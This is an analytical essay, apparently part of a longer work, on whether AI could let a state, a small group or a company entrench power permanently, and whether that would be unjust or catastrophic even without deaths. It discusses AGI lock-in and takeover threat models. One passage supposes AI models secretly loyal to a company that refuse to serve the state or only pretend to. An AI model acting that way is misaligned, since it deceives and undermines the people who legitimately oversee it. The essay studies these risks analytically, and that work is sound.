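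Caplan thinks the main problem was succession. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese resume relatively normal lives after Mao. The successors used their power differently, but the party stayed in power in both countries, which is compatible with the finding that regimes usually survive a ruler's death.

A totalitarian regime could try to choose successors who would never lose faith. But to keep up with freer and more innovative countries, it has to let its future leaders learn from them, and what they learn may destroy their faith. Caplan concludes that the two great dangers are technology that helps to solve the succession problem and movement towards a world government, which would leave no freer country to compare with.

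Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within a thousand years and then last at least another thousand. His estimate drops to 0.1% if the number of countries doesn't fall, and rises to 25% if it falls to one. The technology he considered, cheap genetic screening for personality, changes the estimate much less, lowering it to 3% if parents remain free to choose and raising it to 10% if governments regulate screening heavily. He calls these estimates guesswork and says on his blog, Bet On It, that he has never lost a night's sleep over the scenario.

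His argument assumes that successors lose faith because of exposure to the outside world, but leaders can lose faith because their own policies fail. It also assumes that a captured world government would hold together, though it would have many provinces that might break away.

AI could offer a way out of the dilemma. A regime could use AI to do its research, which would let it keep up with foreign rivals while sheltering its future leaders, or it could do without human successors. But as rivals built better AI, the regime would have to keep replacing its own systems, and it would face the succession problem each time because the new systems would have to be as loyal as the old ones. A world government would have no rivals and could stop upgrading, so Caplan's second condition still matters even if AI satisfies the first.

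### Preserving goals for millions of years

*AGI and Lock-In* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the intellectual work people do, would make it technically feasible for an institution to pursue almost any chosen set of goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

The argument starts from the claim that institutions drift because a constitution is a short text, which later generations read in the light of their own beliefs. With AGI, an institution's founders could store AI systems that understood their goals in detail, and the institution could consult those systems about cases the founders never imagined. Computers can also copy information exactly and correct errors in it, so the institution could keep copies of the systems in many places, compare them regularly and replace any that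 had changed. As 80,000 Hours points out, it could also move the systems to new hardware when the old machines wore out.

Suppose an institution keeps ten copies, each with an independent 1% chance of destruction in any year, and replaces lost copies at the end of the year. The chance of losing all ten in the same year is 0.01^10, or one in 100 billion billion. But the risks would not be independent if a single computer virus could reach and destroy every copy.

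The institution would also need working AI systems to govern, since stored copies can't do that. These systems would learn about the world, and learning could change their goals, but the institution could test them against the stored originals and reset any whose goals had changed. Because AI systems would do the institution's work and defend it, it would not need new generations of human staff with their own ideas.

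This would require developers to know how to give AI systems a goal reliably. The institution would also have to be too powerful for outsiders to overthrow, and Finnveden and his co-authors imagine that most of the world's economic and military powers have agreed to set it up. Somebody would have to want such an institution, and its goals would have to keep making sense in a world its founders could not foresee. Finnveden and his co-authors argue that this kind of lock-in is feasible, which leaves open how likely it is.

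Holden Karnofsky, who had argued that this could be the most important century in history, named lock-in as one of the weakest points in his case. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*, he calls his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy" and says it relied partly on informal notes by Riedel. *AGI and Lock-In* supplies much of the missing engineering detail but offers less on politics.

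80,000 Hours tries to estimate the probability of entrenchment over roughly the next century. It gives a 25% chance that technology will make entrenchment possible, a 25% chance that someone will then attempt it, and a 5% chance that the attempt will succeed, for a combined probability of about 0.3%. The 5% is low partly because 80,000 Hours expects the rest of the world to resist. Changing it to 50% would raise the combined probability to about 3%, and there is very little evidence to show which estimate is closer to the truth.

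### Why AI-backed rule might still end

*Orwell and fictional evidence for dictatorship stability* suggests that people assume dictatorships are stable because *Nineteen Eighty-Four* portrays one that way, although nothing like Orwell's world has ever existed. The warning is fair, since history doesn't support the idea of a permanent regime. The case that AI could make one possible depends entirely on AI removing dangers that every past regime faced.

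AI might not remove the danger of a quarrel among the rulers. In 2019 Nursultan Nazarbayev gave up the presidency of Kazakhstan after 29 years, endorsed Kassym-Jomart Tokayev as his successor and kept much of his power as chairman of the Security Council. In January 2022, during mass protests, Tokayev forced him out of that post and arrested some of his allies. AI would reduce the number of people a ruler has to share power with, but unless that number fell to zero, the people sharing power could still turn on each other. If three people can each command the same automated army, each has a reason to lock out the other two before they do the same. Such a split would probably leave everyone else under a new ruler with the same army.

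AI systems might also prove disloyal. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run, because a regime can't threaten a machine into obedience as it can a person, and because automation will leave many citizens redundant and angry. The first point is strong only if developers can't control AI systems' goals, since otherwise retraining a model would work better than threatening it. Without that control, the regime might well fall, but possibly to the AI systems themselves, and that would not return power to the public. The angry citizens would be dangerous mainly if the regime still needed their labour or had to rely on human police.

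Unforeseen shocks are harder to dismiss as a threat to such a regime. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI could compress a century of technological progress into ten years or less. If a regime's risk of falling depends on how much the world changes rather than how much time passes, ten such years would be as dangerous as a hundred ordinary ones. A regime with a 3% risk of falling in an ordinary year would have only about a 5% chance of surviving them. Early attempts at entrenchment might therefore fail often. But a regime that survived might face fewer surprises afterwards and have better technology than anyone who wanted to remove it.

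These objections count for more over longer periods. If a regime had a 0.5% chance of falling each year, someone born under it who lived for 80 years would have about a two-in-three chance of dying under it, and for that person it would be effectively permanent. Yet its chance of lasting a thousand years would be less than 1%. A regime would need a yearly risk of about one in 1.4 million to have an even chance of lasting a million years. No study of human governments could establish a figure that low, so claims about millions of years depend on the engineering argument alone.

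We should also allow for error in the risk estimate itself. Suppose someone is 90% confident that AI-backed regimes would face the ordinary 3% yearly risk of falling, but thinks there is a 10% chance that the risk would be 0.1%. The chance that such a regime lasts a thousand years is then about 3.7%, almost all of it from the 0.1% case. So someone can expect AI-backed regimes to be about as fragile as past ones and still take the prospect of thousand-year rule seriously.

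### Whether a company could hold on as firmly as a state

Company leaders can become entrenched in their companies. Stead and Hobbs point out that such leaders have had to rely on boards and senior executives, much as heads of state rely on generals, and AI could weaken that dependence too. Employees' support can also matter a great deal. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and took him back within days after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. An executive whose AI systems did most of the work would have less reason to fear losing that support.

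Companies would find it harder to entrench themselves against the rest of society than against competitors. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that advantages in data and computing power reinforce themselves, and that taking part in society may come to require AI systems that a handful of companies control. It predicts that the resulting concentration will be nearly impossible to reverse. That may be true for competitors, but a government can tax a company, break it up, nationalise it or arrest its executives, and data centres are too large to hide or move quickly.

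Such control can end, as the East India Company's did. The company had its own army and ruled much of India, but under a charter from the British state. After the rebellion of 1857, Parliament transferred the company's territories to the Crown.

An AI company might keep its power longer if the government could not function without it. If switching off the company's systems would also shut down hospitals, tax collection and air defence, each new government might put off breaking up the company for fear of the consequences, which would be a kind of consent. That consent would last only as long as the government had no substitute, such as a rival supplier, an openly available model, or the company's own models running in data centres the government had seized.

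A state's attempt to seize a company's AI models would fail if the models were secretly loyal to the company and refused to work for anyone else, or only pretended to. A company whose systems ran the army could then resist the state by force, but if it won, it would effectively be the government. Otherwise, corporate control could be as durable as state control only if the state consented. The state might consent without being well informed, since a ministry that relied on the company's own AI to assess the alternatives might never find out that it could manage without the company.

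## Why entrenched control would be unjust even under a benevolent ruler

Nearly everyone would call a cruel ruler whom nobody could remove unjust, but perhaps only because of the cruelty. To test whether entrenched control is unjust in itself, we need a ruler who treats people well. Suppose five people control the AI systems that run a country's army, courts and industry. Everyone is wealthy by today's standards, the hospitals are excellent, and people can criticise the five without fear of the police. But the five decide everything, and nobody can remove them.

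If the five wrong nobody, then concentrated power is unjust only because of the poverty and persecution that usually come with it. People who prioritize justice would have no reason to object to rulers who avoided both.

### The kind master

On the view Isaiah Berlin made famous, people are free to the extent that others don't interfere with their choices. The five rulers hardly ever interfere, so by this standard their subjects are freer than most people alive today.

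The historian Quentin Skinner and the philosopher Philip Pettit revived a view that they trace to ancient Rome. On this republican view, freedom is the absence of domination, and people can be dominated even if no one interferes with them. Dahl and Nexø point out that Skinner and Pettit rely on the same simple examples of a wife, a slave and a subject whose husband, master or king leaves them alone.

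In republican political theory, a slave becomes freer only when a change in law or custom weakens his master's hold over him. If freedom were just non-interference, a slave with a kind master might be as free as anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* adds that a slave who studied his master's moods and learned to stay in favour would then be making himself freer through flattery, because he would suffer less interference. Republicans apply the same reasoning to countries. In 1769 Joseph Priestley argued that Britain's American colonists lived in servitude, although Britain governed them lightly, because if Britain had the power to make them pay one penny, it also had the power to make them pay their last.

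In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) explains what this power consists of. Someone interferes with your choice if they remove an option, penalize it, mislead you about it, or credibly threaten to do any of these. They dominate you in that choice if they can interfere more or less at will, whether or not they ever do. Pettit's example is an employer who could fire a worker for speaking out about politics but chooses not to, so the worker can speak only with the employer's permission.

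Pettit reserves the serious complaint for basic liberties, such as speaking, moving house and managing one's own affairs. He thinks people have enough protection in these if they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference, which he calls the eyeball test. The subjects of the five would fail this test because they would know that their incomes and their right to criticise last only as long as the five allow. That would give them good reason to defer even if the five had never punished anyone.

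Some philosophers reply that our real fear is interference. *Being Free, Feeling Free* states the objection as the view that freedom depends on how likely interference is, not on whether it is possible. On this view, if the five will almost certainly never turn on their subjects, the subjects are almost entirely free. Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, agree that probability matters, since they want societies to make non-domination as probable as possible. But republicans want to reduce the master's power, so they don't count a low risk of interference as freedom if it comes only from his good character.

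Entrenchment should also worry people who hold the probability view. If the five or their successors had a 1% chance each year of turning against their subjects, the chance of this happening within fifty years would be about 40%. Voters could remove a democratic leader who did this, but the subjects of the five would have no such protection.

The five could try to meet the objection by publishing laws and building AI systems that refuse any order to break or change them, a guarantee no human civil service could give. Republican theorists disagree about whether this would end the domination. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some think power is acceptable if effective, publicly known rules reliably control it. On that view, the five might no longer dominate their subjects. Pettit and others think the people subject to the power must control it themselves. In his example,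 Andrea gives Bob the keys to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return them only after 24 hours' notice. Bob can refuse her tonight without dominating her, because she set the terms and can have the keys back tomorrow. The subjects of the five did not choose the laws and cannot change them, so on Pettit's view they would still be dominated.

### From a friendly AI to a friendly oligarch

The computer scientist Marvin Minsky suggested that, if we were lucky, superintelligent machines might keep us as pets. The philosopher Robert Sparrow used the republican view to argue that we should not want even a friendly superintelligence to exist. He reasoned that we should want to be free, and therefore should not want anything to dominate us, and that such an AI would dominate us however friendly it was. *Freedom, AI and God* (Luck, 2024) sets out this argument in order to criticise it.

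Sparrow argues that an AI that interfered only for our own good would still do so at its own discretion, even if it asked what we wanted and did as we said. Sparrow thinks the ultimate check on a government is its citizens' ability to overthrow it, and doubts that we could overthrow a superintelligence.

Luck replies that the argument proves too much, since nobody could overthrow God either, yet many people who value freedom would be glad if God existed. Luck concludes that we should want as much freedom as is compatible with someone being able to stop us for the right reasons. In one of Luck's examples, a decadent future humanity decides to attack every alien civilisation that might threaten it, and only an AI that can overrule humanity prevents the slaughter. Parents, too, need some discretionary power over their children to raise them properly.

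The defence of benevolent domination is much weaker when the ruler is a person or a company with AI. Luck defends only a dominator who would interfere when it was right to do so, and is not confident that even a friendly superintelligence would qualify. The people in control would be ordinary people with better tools. Parents can claim to know better than a three-year-old, who will eventually grow up and leave home, but nobody can claim that kind of authority over millions of adults.

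When the master is human, it is also clearer whom to blame and what to change. Steingrüber and Baum (2025) argue in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* that if the rules built into an AI system coerce its users, whoever chose the rules is the coercer and the AI is only the means. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) notes that republicans usually respond to domination by reforming institutions, but argues that reform has no target when the domination comes from the gap in ability between a superintelligence and its overseers. The five, by contrast, have their advantage because they control the AI systems. A parliament or court with comparable systems could check them, so reform would still have a target until they had entrenched themselves.

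In one respect a human ruler may be worse than a machine. The philosopher Niko Kolodny thinks the more serious wrong is subordination, or having to live as another person's inferior. By Pettit's account, Kolodny holds that only individual people can subordinate one another, so the five could do it but an AI system or a corporation could not. Kolodny also holds that subordination exists only if people notice the difference in power. In the scenario where elections continue while a few oligarchs secretly decide everything, voters who never noticed the oligarchs' power would not be their subordinates, but Pettit would say that the oligarchs still dominated them. Pettit's answer seems better, since otherwise the oligarchs could end the wrong by hiding their power more carefully.

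### Authority and fair shares

A legitimate ruler, meaning one with a right to rule, still dominates people if no one can check the ruler's power. If voters freely gave a president unlimited emergency powers, for example, the president would have their authorisation and still dominate them.

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales borrows the example of a basketball coach who decides how the players train and which positions they play. The coach has power over the players but doesn't disempower them, because they consent to this power and it serves their interests. The five rulers also serve their subjects' interests, but their subjects never consented to their rule.

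Good decisions would not make up for this. Every law disappoints somebody, and Pettit's *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* proposes that the losers should be able to put their loss down to tough luck rather than to a ruler who is hostile or indifferent to them. They can if they share equally in controlling the government, by electing it and by challenging its decisions in the courts, the media and the streets. Suppose the five build a spaceport on a stretch of coast that most people wanted to keep wild. In a democracy the losers could campaign to reverse the decision, but here they can only hope that the five change their minds.

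Steingrüber and Baum explain why it may not be enough for the five to say that they decided correctly, perhaps on the advice of an AI that reasons better than any voter. Reasonable people disagree about what is right and nobody can prove who is correct, so a ruler who imposes one answer lacks the justification that certainty would provide. Supporters of democracy hope to provide a different justification by giving everyone a say.

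Steingrüber and Baum don't think this settles the matter. Democratic procedures also rest on moral assumptions that people could reject, such as that everyone's vote should count equally. And a ruler might justify a decision by weighing rival moral theories according to their plausibility. But that would at most justify that particular decision, and the five would still have to explain why they should make every decision forever.

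Unfair distribution is the weakest ground for calling this case unjust, because everyone is rich. Suppose each of the country's 100 million people receives $200,000 a year, while each of the five receives $200 billion. Pettit would object that the $200,000 is an allowance the five could stop. He would not object to the gap itself, because his republicanism requires people to relate to one another as equals, which is compatible with some being much richer than others.

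Other egalitarians would object to the gap itself. The philosopher John Rawls held that economic inequalities are just only if they benefit the worst-off as much as possible, and sharing out the five's income would give everyone else another $10,000 a year. He also held that, in a reasonably prosperous society, no amount of wealth could compensate people for unequal basic liberties. The burdens may be unfair too, because many people would have lost their occupations to AI systems that learned from their own work, while the owners of those systems gained control of a country.

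### States, companies and platforms

All three grounds apply to a state. Legitimacy matters most there, because few people can choose which state they live under. Pettit thinks a state can avoid dominating people if they control how it makes its laws. An AI-backed state that nobody could vote out would fail that condition however good its laws were.

A company can dominate its workers and anyone who depends on its products. But an ordinary shop needs no mandate from voters, so the objection about legitimacy is weak as long as people deal with a company voluntarily. Steingrüber and Baum imagine an AI assistant that refuses to buy meat. If its user can easily switch to another assistant or walk to a shop, it is no more coercive than a vegan supermarket. If the assistant becomes the standard way of shopping, however, its maker's values become a rule for everyone. The company is then governing,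 and it needs the same kind of authority as a government. It also has more responsibility for how its gains are shared, particularly if it has grown too powerful for the state to tax.

*Digital Domination* (Hamilton 2025) argues that online platforms already dominate people. In one example, a man shops for an engagement ring in a private browser window so that targeted advertisements don't spoil the surprise for his partner. Nobody has interfered with him, but he changes his behaviour to avoid an algorithm he can't control.

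Hamilton's political examples are more serious. Myanmar's military used Facebook to incite hatred and genocide against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority, and Facebook had to decide whether to allow the posts. Before an important election in Turkey, Elon Musk complied with the government's demands to censor some content on X. OpenAI cut off access for a man who had built a chatbot to run for mayor. The last decision may have been sensible, but in each case a company made a political decision in which the people affected had no say.

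Hamilton anticipates the reply that people can leave these services. Leaving Google's could mean giving up email and documents that people need for work, and someone who quits social media still has to live under the politicians its users elect. Hamilton acknowledges that recent research dispels some fears about how much these algorithms harm people, but argues that the power to influence society is objectionable whether or not it harms them.

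That goes too far. If a platform can do little to change what people think, it has less power over them, so the research is evidence against that part of the charge. But the research does not affect the complaint that a few executives decide who may speak, which concerns legitimacy as well as domination. Platforms are also some way from being entrenched. Hamilton notes that the United States forced a sale of TikTok and that the European Union has passed two laws to restrain large technology companies, so governments can still check platforms, though slowly. *Digital Domination* says little about who gets the money, so it does not show that platforms are unjust because of unfair distribution.

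### Who would suffer first

The five treat everyone well, but any real group would first have to gain power, and people with little protection would probably suffer most in the process. Pettit points out that poverty, ill health and racist or sexist norms expose people to domination by others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) describes warehouses where algorithms set workloads and cut the hours of workers who fall behind, or even fire them. The workers typically have no way to contest this, and those without savings or another job offer can't easily leave.

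Chinese police in Xinjiang monitor the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority, with a system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. It combines data from cameras, checkpoints, phones and home visits, and flags people for investigation. Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the system's mobile app and published the results in 2019. The app flagged people who used too much electricity, avoided their neighbours or seldom left by the front door. The authorities sent some of those flagged by the system to detention camps.

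The detentions were plain interference, but the system also affected people it never flagged, who had reason to use the front door and greet the neighbours to avoid suspicion. The case shows that AI-assisted control can wrong a disadvantaged group now, which meets the justice priority even on a strict reading. It doesn't show that AI creates entrenched control, because the Communist Party controlled Xinjiang long before it had this technology.

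A minority might not be safe even under a popular ruler. If 98% of people were content, the ruler could mistreat the other 2% and face few consequences. Democracies mistreat minorities too, but a minority in a democracy can at least go to court or trade its votes for protection.

### Reasons to accept a benevolent ruler

Welfarists believe that only the effects on people's lives matter. If the subjects of the five are healthy, rich and happy, a welfarist can object to the risk that this won't last, or to a loss of future value, but not to the arrangement itself. A welfarist can also explain why the arrangement makes us uneasy. Rulers with unchecked power have abused it so often that we have learned to fear them, and the fear persists even when we imagine a kind one. Kolodny, as Pettit reports, traces our distaste for subordination to the pecking orders of other social animals. This origin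 makes the distaste less reliable as evidence of injustice, though it doesn't prove the distaste mistaken.

Suppose a woman discovers at forty that her parents secretly arranged every job offer she ever received. They chose well, and she has had a happy career. Most people would think she had a complaint about more than the shock of finding out. A strict welfarist, who believes that only welfare matters, has to deny this. The example won't persuade anyone already sure of that view, but it suggests that our objection to benevolent control doesn't depend entirely on fear of abuse.

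Republicans should concede that freedom from domination isn't the only thing that matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an imaginary community where laws regulate the smallest details of life, but everyone knows the laws and nobody can apply them arbitrarily. Few people would want to live there, which suggests that non-interference has a value of its own, and the five do provide it. Someone who left a poor and violent democracy to live under the five might be making a reasonable choice, because their rule could be unjust and still be better than some of the alternatives.

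Others think private power is acceptable if people can take their business elsewhere. *Market Freedom as Antipower* (Taylor 2013) argues that republicans should celebrate competitive markets, because competition restrains market power and in the limit eliminates it. An employer has little power over a worker whom ten other firms would hire tomorrow at the same wage. This is a good answer to some complaints about companies today, but it works only while people have somewhere else to go. If AI did most of the work, those ten firms might not hire anyone. The subjects of the five could perhaps emigrate, but only if a freer country would take them.

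Entrenched control is harder to call unjust if people consented to it. Suppose 90% of voters had chosen the five in a fair referendum, knowing that the decision was permanent. The five would then have an authority that no usurper has. But a tenth of the voters would have refused, and a century later nobody who voted would be alive. Unlike Andrea, who could ask for her keys back, neither the voters nor their descendants could reverse the decision. John Stuart Mill argued that freedom does not include the freedom to sell oneself into slavery, and giving away one's grandchildren's freedom is even harder to defend.

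### Whether domination comes in degrees

If the bridging claim is to connect present harms with a future catastrophe through domination, the mild forms that exist today and the extreme form must be the same wrong. Pettit lists five ways in which domination over a choice can vary:

- how willing the powerful party is to interfere
- whether its advantage is lasting or a lucky opportunity
- whether it actually interferes
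- whether it can remove an option, or only penalise or misrepresent it
- how much difficulty or danger interference would involve

A platform that can bury someone's posts has a fairly lasting advantage, but its users can usually speak elsewhere, and it risks losing customers or provoking a new law. The five could remove almost any option at no risk to themselves.

So domination comes in degrees, but Pettit also treats being a free person as a status, which people have if their basic liberties are adequately secure. A platform's users might suffer some domination and still meet the threshold for being free people, while the subjects of the five would fall far below it. Someone with the justice priority could therefore accept that the two cases involve the same kind of power and still deny that the users are victims of a serious injustice.

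Setting the standard for domination too low would also make the comparison worthless. The political theorist Keith Dowding, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, pointed out that for any person, some group could always stop them doing something if its members acted together. If that were enough for domination, everyone would be dominated all the time.

The philosopher Frank Lovett answers that a group dominates only if its members are ready to act together. A class of students could chase their professor out of the room, but none of them expects the others to join in, so they don't dominate the professor. By contrast, diners in an expensive restaurant can rely on one another and the staff to eject a homeless man who has come in to use the toilet. AI could weaken the kind of protection the professor has, because someone who commands an automated police force doesn't need other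 people to join in.

Entrenchment also takes away people's remedies, which Pettit's five variations don't fully capture. A worker with an overbearing boss can vote for better labour laws, and the users of a platform can ask their legislature to regulate it. These remedies are slow and often fail, but they exist because nobody controls everything. Under entrenched control, people would lose them along with their liberties. They would have the same complaint as the worker and the platform's users, but only the people they were complaining about would have the power to act on it.

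## Why it may count as a catastrophe even without mass death

A wrong can be serious without being a large enough loss to fall under the tail-risk priority. Suppose the five rulers extend their control from one country to the whole world. They buy companies, advise ministers and quietly gain control of the AI systems that foreign armies depend on, and nobody dies. Whether this is a catastrophe depends on how we measure catastrophes, and by some common measures there is no loss.

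### Counting deaths

Catastrophe aversion means giving a loss concentrated in one event more weight than the same total loss spread over many events. Regulators sometimes build it into their rules. Dutch guidelines for plants that handle dangerous chemicals allow a one-in-100,000 chance each year of an accident that kills ten or more people, but only a one-in-ten-million chance of one that kills 100 or more. The limit is therefore a hundred times stricter for an accident ten times as deadly.

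A simple way to express this attitude is to square the number of deaths in each event:

- 1,000 accidents that kill one person each: 1,000 × 1² = 1,000
- One accident that kills 1,000 people: 1,000² = 1,000,000
- A takeover that kills nobody: 0² = 0

Cubing the deaths would make the large accident count for even more, but the takeover would still score zero, as it would on any measure that starts at zero and rises with deaths. Someone who prioritizes tail risks because they find mass death especially horrifying therefore has no reason, so far, to worry about a bloodless takeover.

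Saeri and colleagues compare their survey with a forecasting tournament that set the threshold for catastrophe at 800 million deaths. By that standard, a forecaster who was certain that a junta would rule the world by 2030 without killing anyone should have given a 0% chance that the junta would cause a catastrophe.

Counting deaths makes sense because people who disagree about democracy and liberty still agree that deaths are bad, and they can check the number afterwards. If a regulator tried to put a figure on lost liberty, people would keep disputing it.

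Even someone who counts only deaths should hesitate to put a bloodless takeover's toll at zero, because killing may follow. 80,000 Hours gives the example of the Khmer Rouge, who murdered a quarter of all Cambodians while they held unchecked power from 1975 to 1979. If an unchecked world government had a 5% chance of ever doing the same to 8 billion people, the expected number of deaths would be 0.05 × 0.25 × 8 billion, or 100 million, which is comparable to a terrible pandemic. But a reliable guarantee against killing would remove this worry, even if the five people in charge still decided everything forever.

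### Counting lost potential

People who study existential risk have mostly used wider definitions. The best-known one, from a 2002 paper by Nick Bostrom, defines an existential risk as one that threatens either to annihilate intelligent life that began on Earth or to "permanently and drastically curtail its potential" (quoted in Torres 2015, *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*). Bostrom's examples included a repressive world government.

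Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, roughly the range of good futures still open to us. Ord's account has three types of existential catastrophe, which are extinction, a collapse of civilisation from which we could never recover, and an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation survives but can't escape from a bad form. Ord sorts dystopias by who wants them. In some, hardly anyone does, but people can't coordinate to change things. In others, a small group enforces its wishes on everyone else. In the third kind, most people mistakenly want the world they have.

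A successful seizure of power would be the enforced kind. Drift looks more like the kind that hardly anyone wants, and it could happen without anyone planning the outcome or dying. Kulveit and colleagues also call its end point an existential catastrophe, because humanity would have permanently lost its influence.

In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) explains why existential catastrophe shouldn't be defined as extinction alone. Humanity will die out eventually, whatever we do, so only premature extinction can be a catastrophe. If humans evolved into another intelligent and sentient species, the end of *Homo sapiens* might be no loss. Even a definition that allowed for this would leave out outcomes that seem similarly bad, such as an oppressive totalitarian regime that uses advanced technology to control the whole world permanently, so that most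 future people live in very poor conditions. This example doesn't settle whether rule by the five, whose subjects live well, would also be a catastrophe.

Greaves also notes that philosophers disagree about how bad extinction would be. Some think an outcome is bad only if it is bad for somebody, and it is unclear who suffers when future people never exist. Others give far more weight to preventing suffering than to creating happiness, or think humans do so much harm to other animals that the world would be better without us. Greaves expects many of these people to regard a totalitarian takeover as a catastrophe anyway.

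By contrast, *Existential risk is badly named*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that most ethical and empirical views would make preventing extinction a priority, and it treats other losses of potential as a separate question. Extinction would kill everyone alive, which is terrible even for someone who doesn't care about future generations. But Greaves's point matters more here, because a lasting tyranny would have living victims in every generation. We can therefore call it a catastrophe without relying on the disputed claim that it is bad for people not to be born.

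*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* defines permanent disempowerment as humanity losing meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course, with no realistic way of getting it back. The paper adds that people might survive and even prosper in such a world. This definition fits a takeover by AI systems, but under the five, some humans would still control civilisation's course. Their rule meets the definition only if "humanity" means people in general rather than any human at all. That reading is reasonable, but it makes the distribution of power part of the definition, and someone who cares only about how well the future goes could reject it.

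Wide definitions can also cover too much. Suppose our descendants live happily in the solar system for as long as the sun allows but never reach the billions of galaxies they might have settled. They would have lost most of their potential in Bostrom's sense. Few people would call this a catastrophe, since nobody today has those galaxies or is counting on them. So even if entrenched control fits the definition, we still need to know whether people have reason to mind the loss.

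### A catastrophe that nobody could confirm

If a catastrophe has to be permanent, people living through one can't be certain that it is happening. Greaves imagines an observer just after an AI-assisted global takeover, when the new regime looks permanent but might still fall. If an existential catastrophe is an event that in fact destroys a large fraction of the value of humanity's future, this observer can't yet tell whether one has occurred.

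Greaves's alternative is to define an existential catastrophe by how much expected value the event destroys. Suppose a takeover has a 30% chance of being permanent, that permanent control would destroy half the value of the future, and that temporary control would destroy almost none. Under the first definition, there is a 30% chance that an existential catastrophe has occurred. Under the second, the takeover has already destroyed 15% of the future's expected value, and whether that counts as an existential catastrophe depends on the threshold we choose. The reason to prevent the takeover is the same under both definitions. Greaves tentatively suggests that the second definition is equivalent to Ord's, which refers to potential, once we understand potential properly.

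Greaves then considers whether only losses within the event itself should count. The deaths in the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami were part of the tsunami, whereas nearly all the harm of a permanent takeover would come later. Greaves rejects this restriction because it would exclude even extinction, where most of the loss is the future that never happens.

A permanent takeover has a single cause, but its subjects would experience it as a diffuse harm, with one person shut out of a career and another unable to appeal a decision. Whether catastrophe aversion applies to it depends on why someone gives extra weight to concentrated losses. If the reason is the horror of many deaths at once, the extra weight doesn't apply to a bloodless takeover. If the reason is that a society can recover from many small losses but perhaps not from one huge one, it very clearly applies to entrenched control, which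 takes away the means of recovery.

### How a small loss adds up

Measuring welfare instead of deaths gives the takeover a score we can compare with other disasters. Take one year of ordinary life as the unit. Suppose entrenched control makes life 10% worse for 8 billion people, so that each of them loses the equivalent of a tenth of a year every year. Compare this with a pandemic that kills 100 million people who would each have lived another 40 years:

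- Pandemic: 100 million × 40 = 4 billion years lost
- Control for five years: 8 billion × 0.1 × 5 = 4 billion years lost
- Control for a thousand years: 8 billion × 0.1 × 1,000 = 800 billion years lost

The two losses are equal after five years, and after a thousand the loss from entrenched control is 200 times as large. The regime gets no worse in that time, so the claim that it is a catastrophe depends on how long it lasts.

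Some people will reject the comparison at the five-year mark because they think small losses to many people don't add up to the loss of a life. On this view, 100 million deaths are far worse than five slightly worse years for everybody, whatever the total losses. This view is respectable, but anyone who holds it needs a different reason to fear entrenched control, such as the chance of atrocities or the wrong of domination.

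Others will accept the calculation but doubt that the regime would last a thousand years. A 3% yearly risk of falling seems realistic for past autocracies, and a regime with that risk would last about 33 years on average and do roughly seven times the damage of the pandemic. Someone who is 90% confident in the 3% figure, but gives a 10% chance to a regime that lasts a thousand years on average, should expect about 130 years of control and 26 times the pandemic's damage. More than three-quarters of that expected damage comes from the unlikely case, so the comparison with a pandemic depends heavily on a possibility that most historical evidence is against.

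The size of the loss also depends on whose losses are counted. A takeover would affect who meets whom and when they have children, so after a few generations nobody born under the regime would have existed without it. Greaves uses the same fact to show that helping somebody cross the road could, by changing who is born, lead to a totalitarian takeover a century later. If the people born under the regime have lives worth living, it is hard to say that the takeover made any of them worse off. Someone who counts only harms to particular people might therefore include only people alive today. If they have 40 years left on average, the loss is 8 billion × 0.1 × 40, or 32 billion years. That is eight times the loss from the pandemic, and it would not grow even if the regime lasted forever.

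Measured by lost potential, the thousand-year regime is nowhere near an existential catastrophe, despite being 200 times as bad as the pandemic. If humanity would otherwise survive for a million years at its present size, a 10% loss for a thousand of those years would be only 0.01% of the total. Even a permanent 10% loss might not be drastic enough for Bostrom's definition. So two people with the tail-risk priority could agree on every fact about this regime and still disagree about whether it is one of the worst things that could happen.

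### Whether life under the few might be good

80,000 Hours gives three reasons why a future with extremely concentrated power might turn out all right. AI might produce so much wealth that most people would live better than the richest do today, if the rulers allowed it. Autocrats repress people partly to stay in power, so rulers who could never lose power would have less reason to censor critics or torture dissidents. The people who ended up in charge might also be unusually capable and well-meaning, particularly if they had taken control reluctantly to stop a reckless race.

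If life under such rulers were 10% better instead of 10% worse, the same calculation would give a gain of 800 billion years. 80,000 Hours doesn't find the three reasons compelling but thinks they are plausible enough to take into account.

The gain shrinks or disappears when we compare that future with the right alternative, one in which power is dispersed and AI probably still makes people much richer. Suppose welfare would double if many people shared control and rise by 80% if only a few had it. People ruled by those few would be far better off than we are, but 10% worse off than they would have been under shared control. They would probably never find out, because they couldn't observe the alternative.

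Unchecked abuse is a more direct worry. Rulers who are safe from revolt have less need for cruelty but also less need for restraint, and they could still be cruel out of spite or fanaticism. 80,000 Hours adds that people willing to seize power are quite likely to have other bad traits, and that even good rulers would be strongly tempted to disregard other people's interests once these became inconvenient.

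If twenty rulers each reign for fifty years, and each has a 5% chance of being a tyrant, the public will suffer fifty years of tyranny on average over the thousand years. If it could remove tyrants after five years, the average would fall to about five. If the first ruler instead uses AI to keep his own wishes in force for the whole thousand years, the average is again fifty years, because there is a 5% chance of a thousand years of tyranny. But the bad outcome is now a thousand years without relief, and anyone averse to catastrophe should find that worse.

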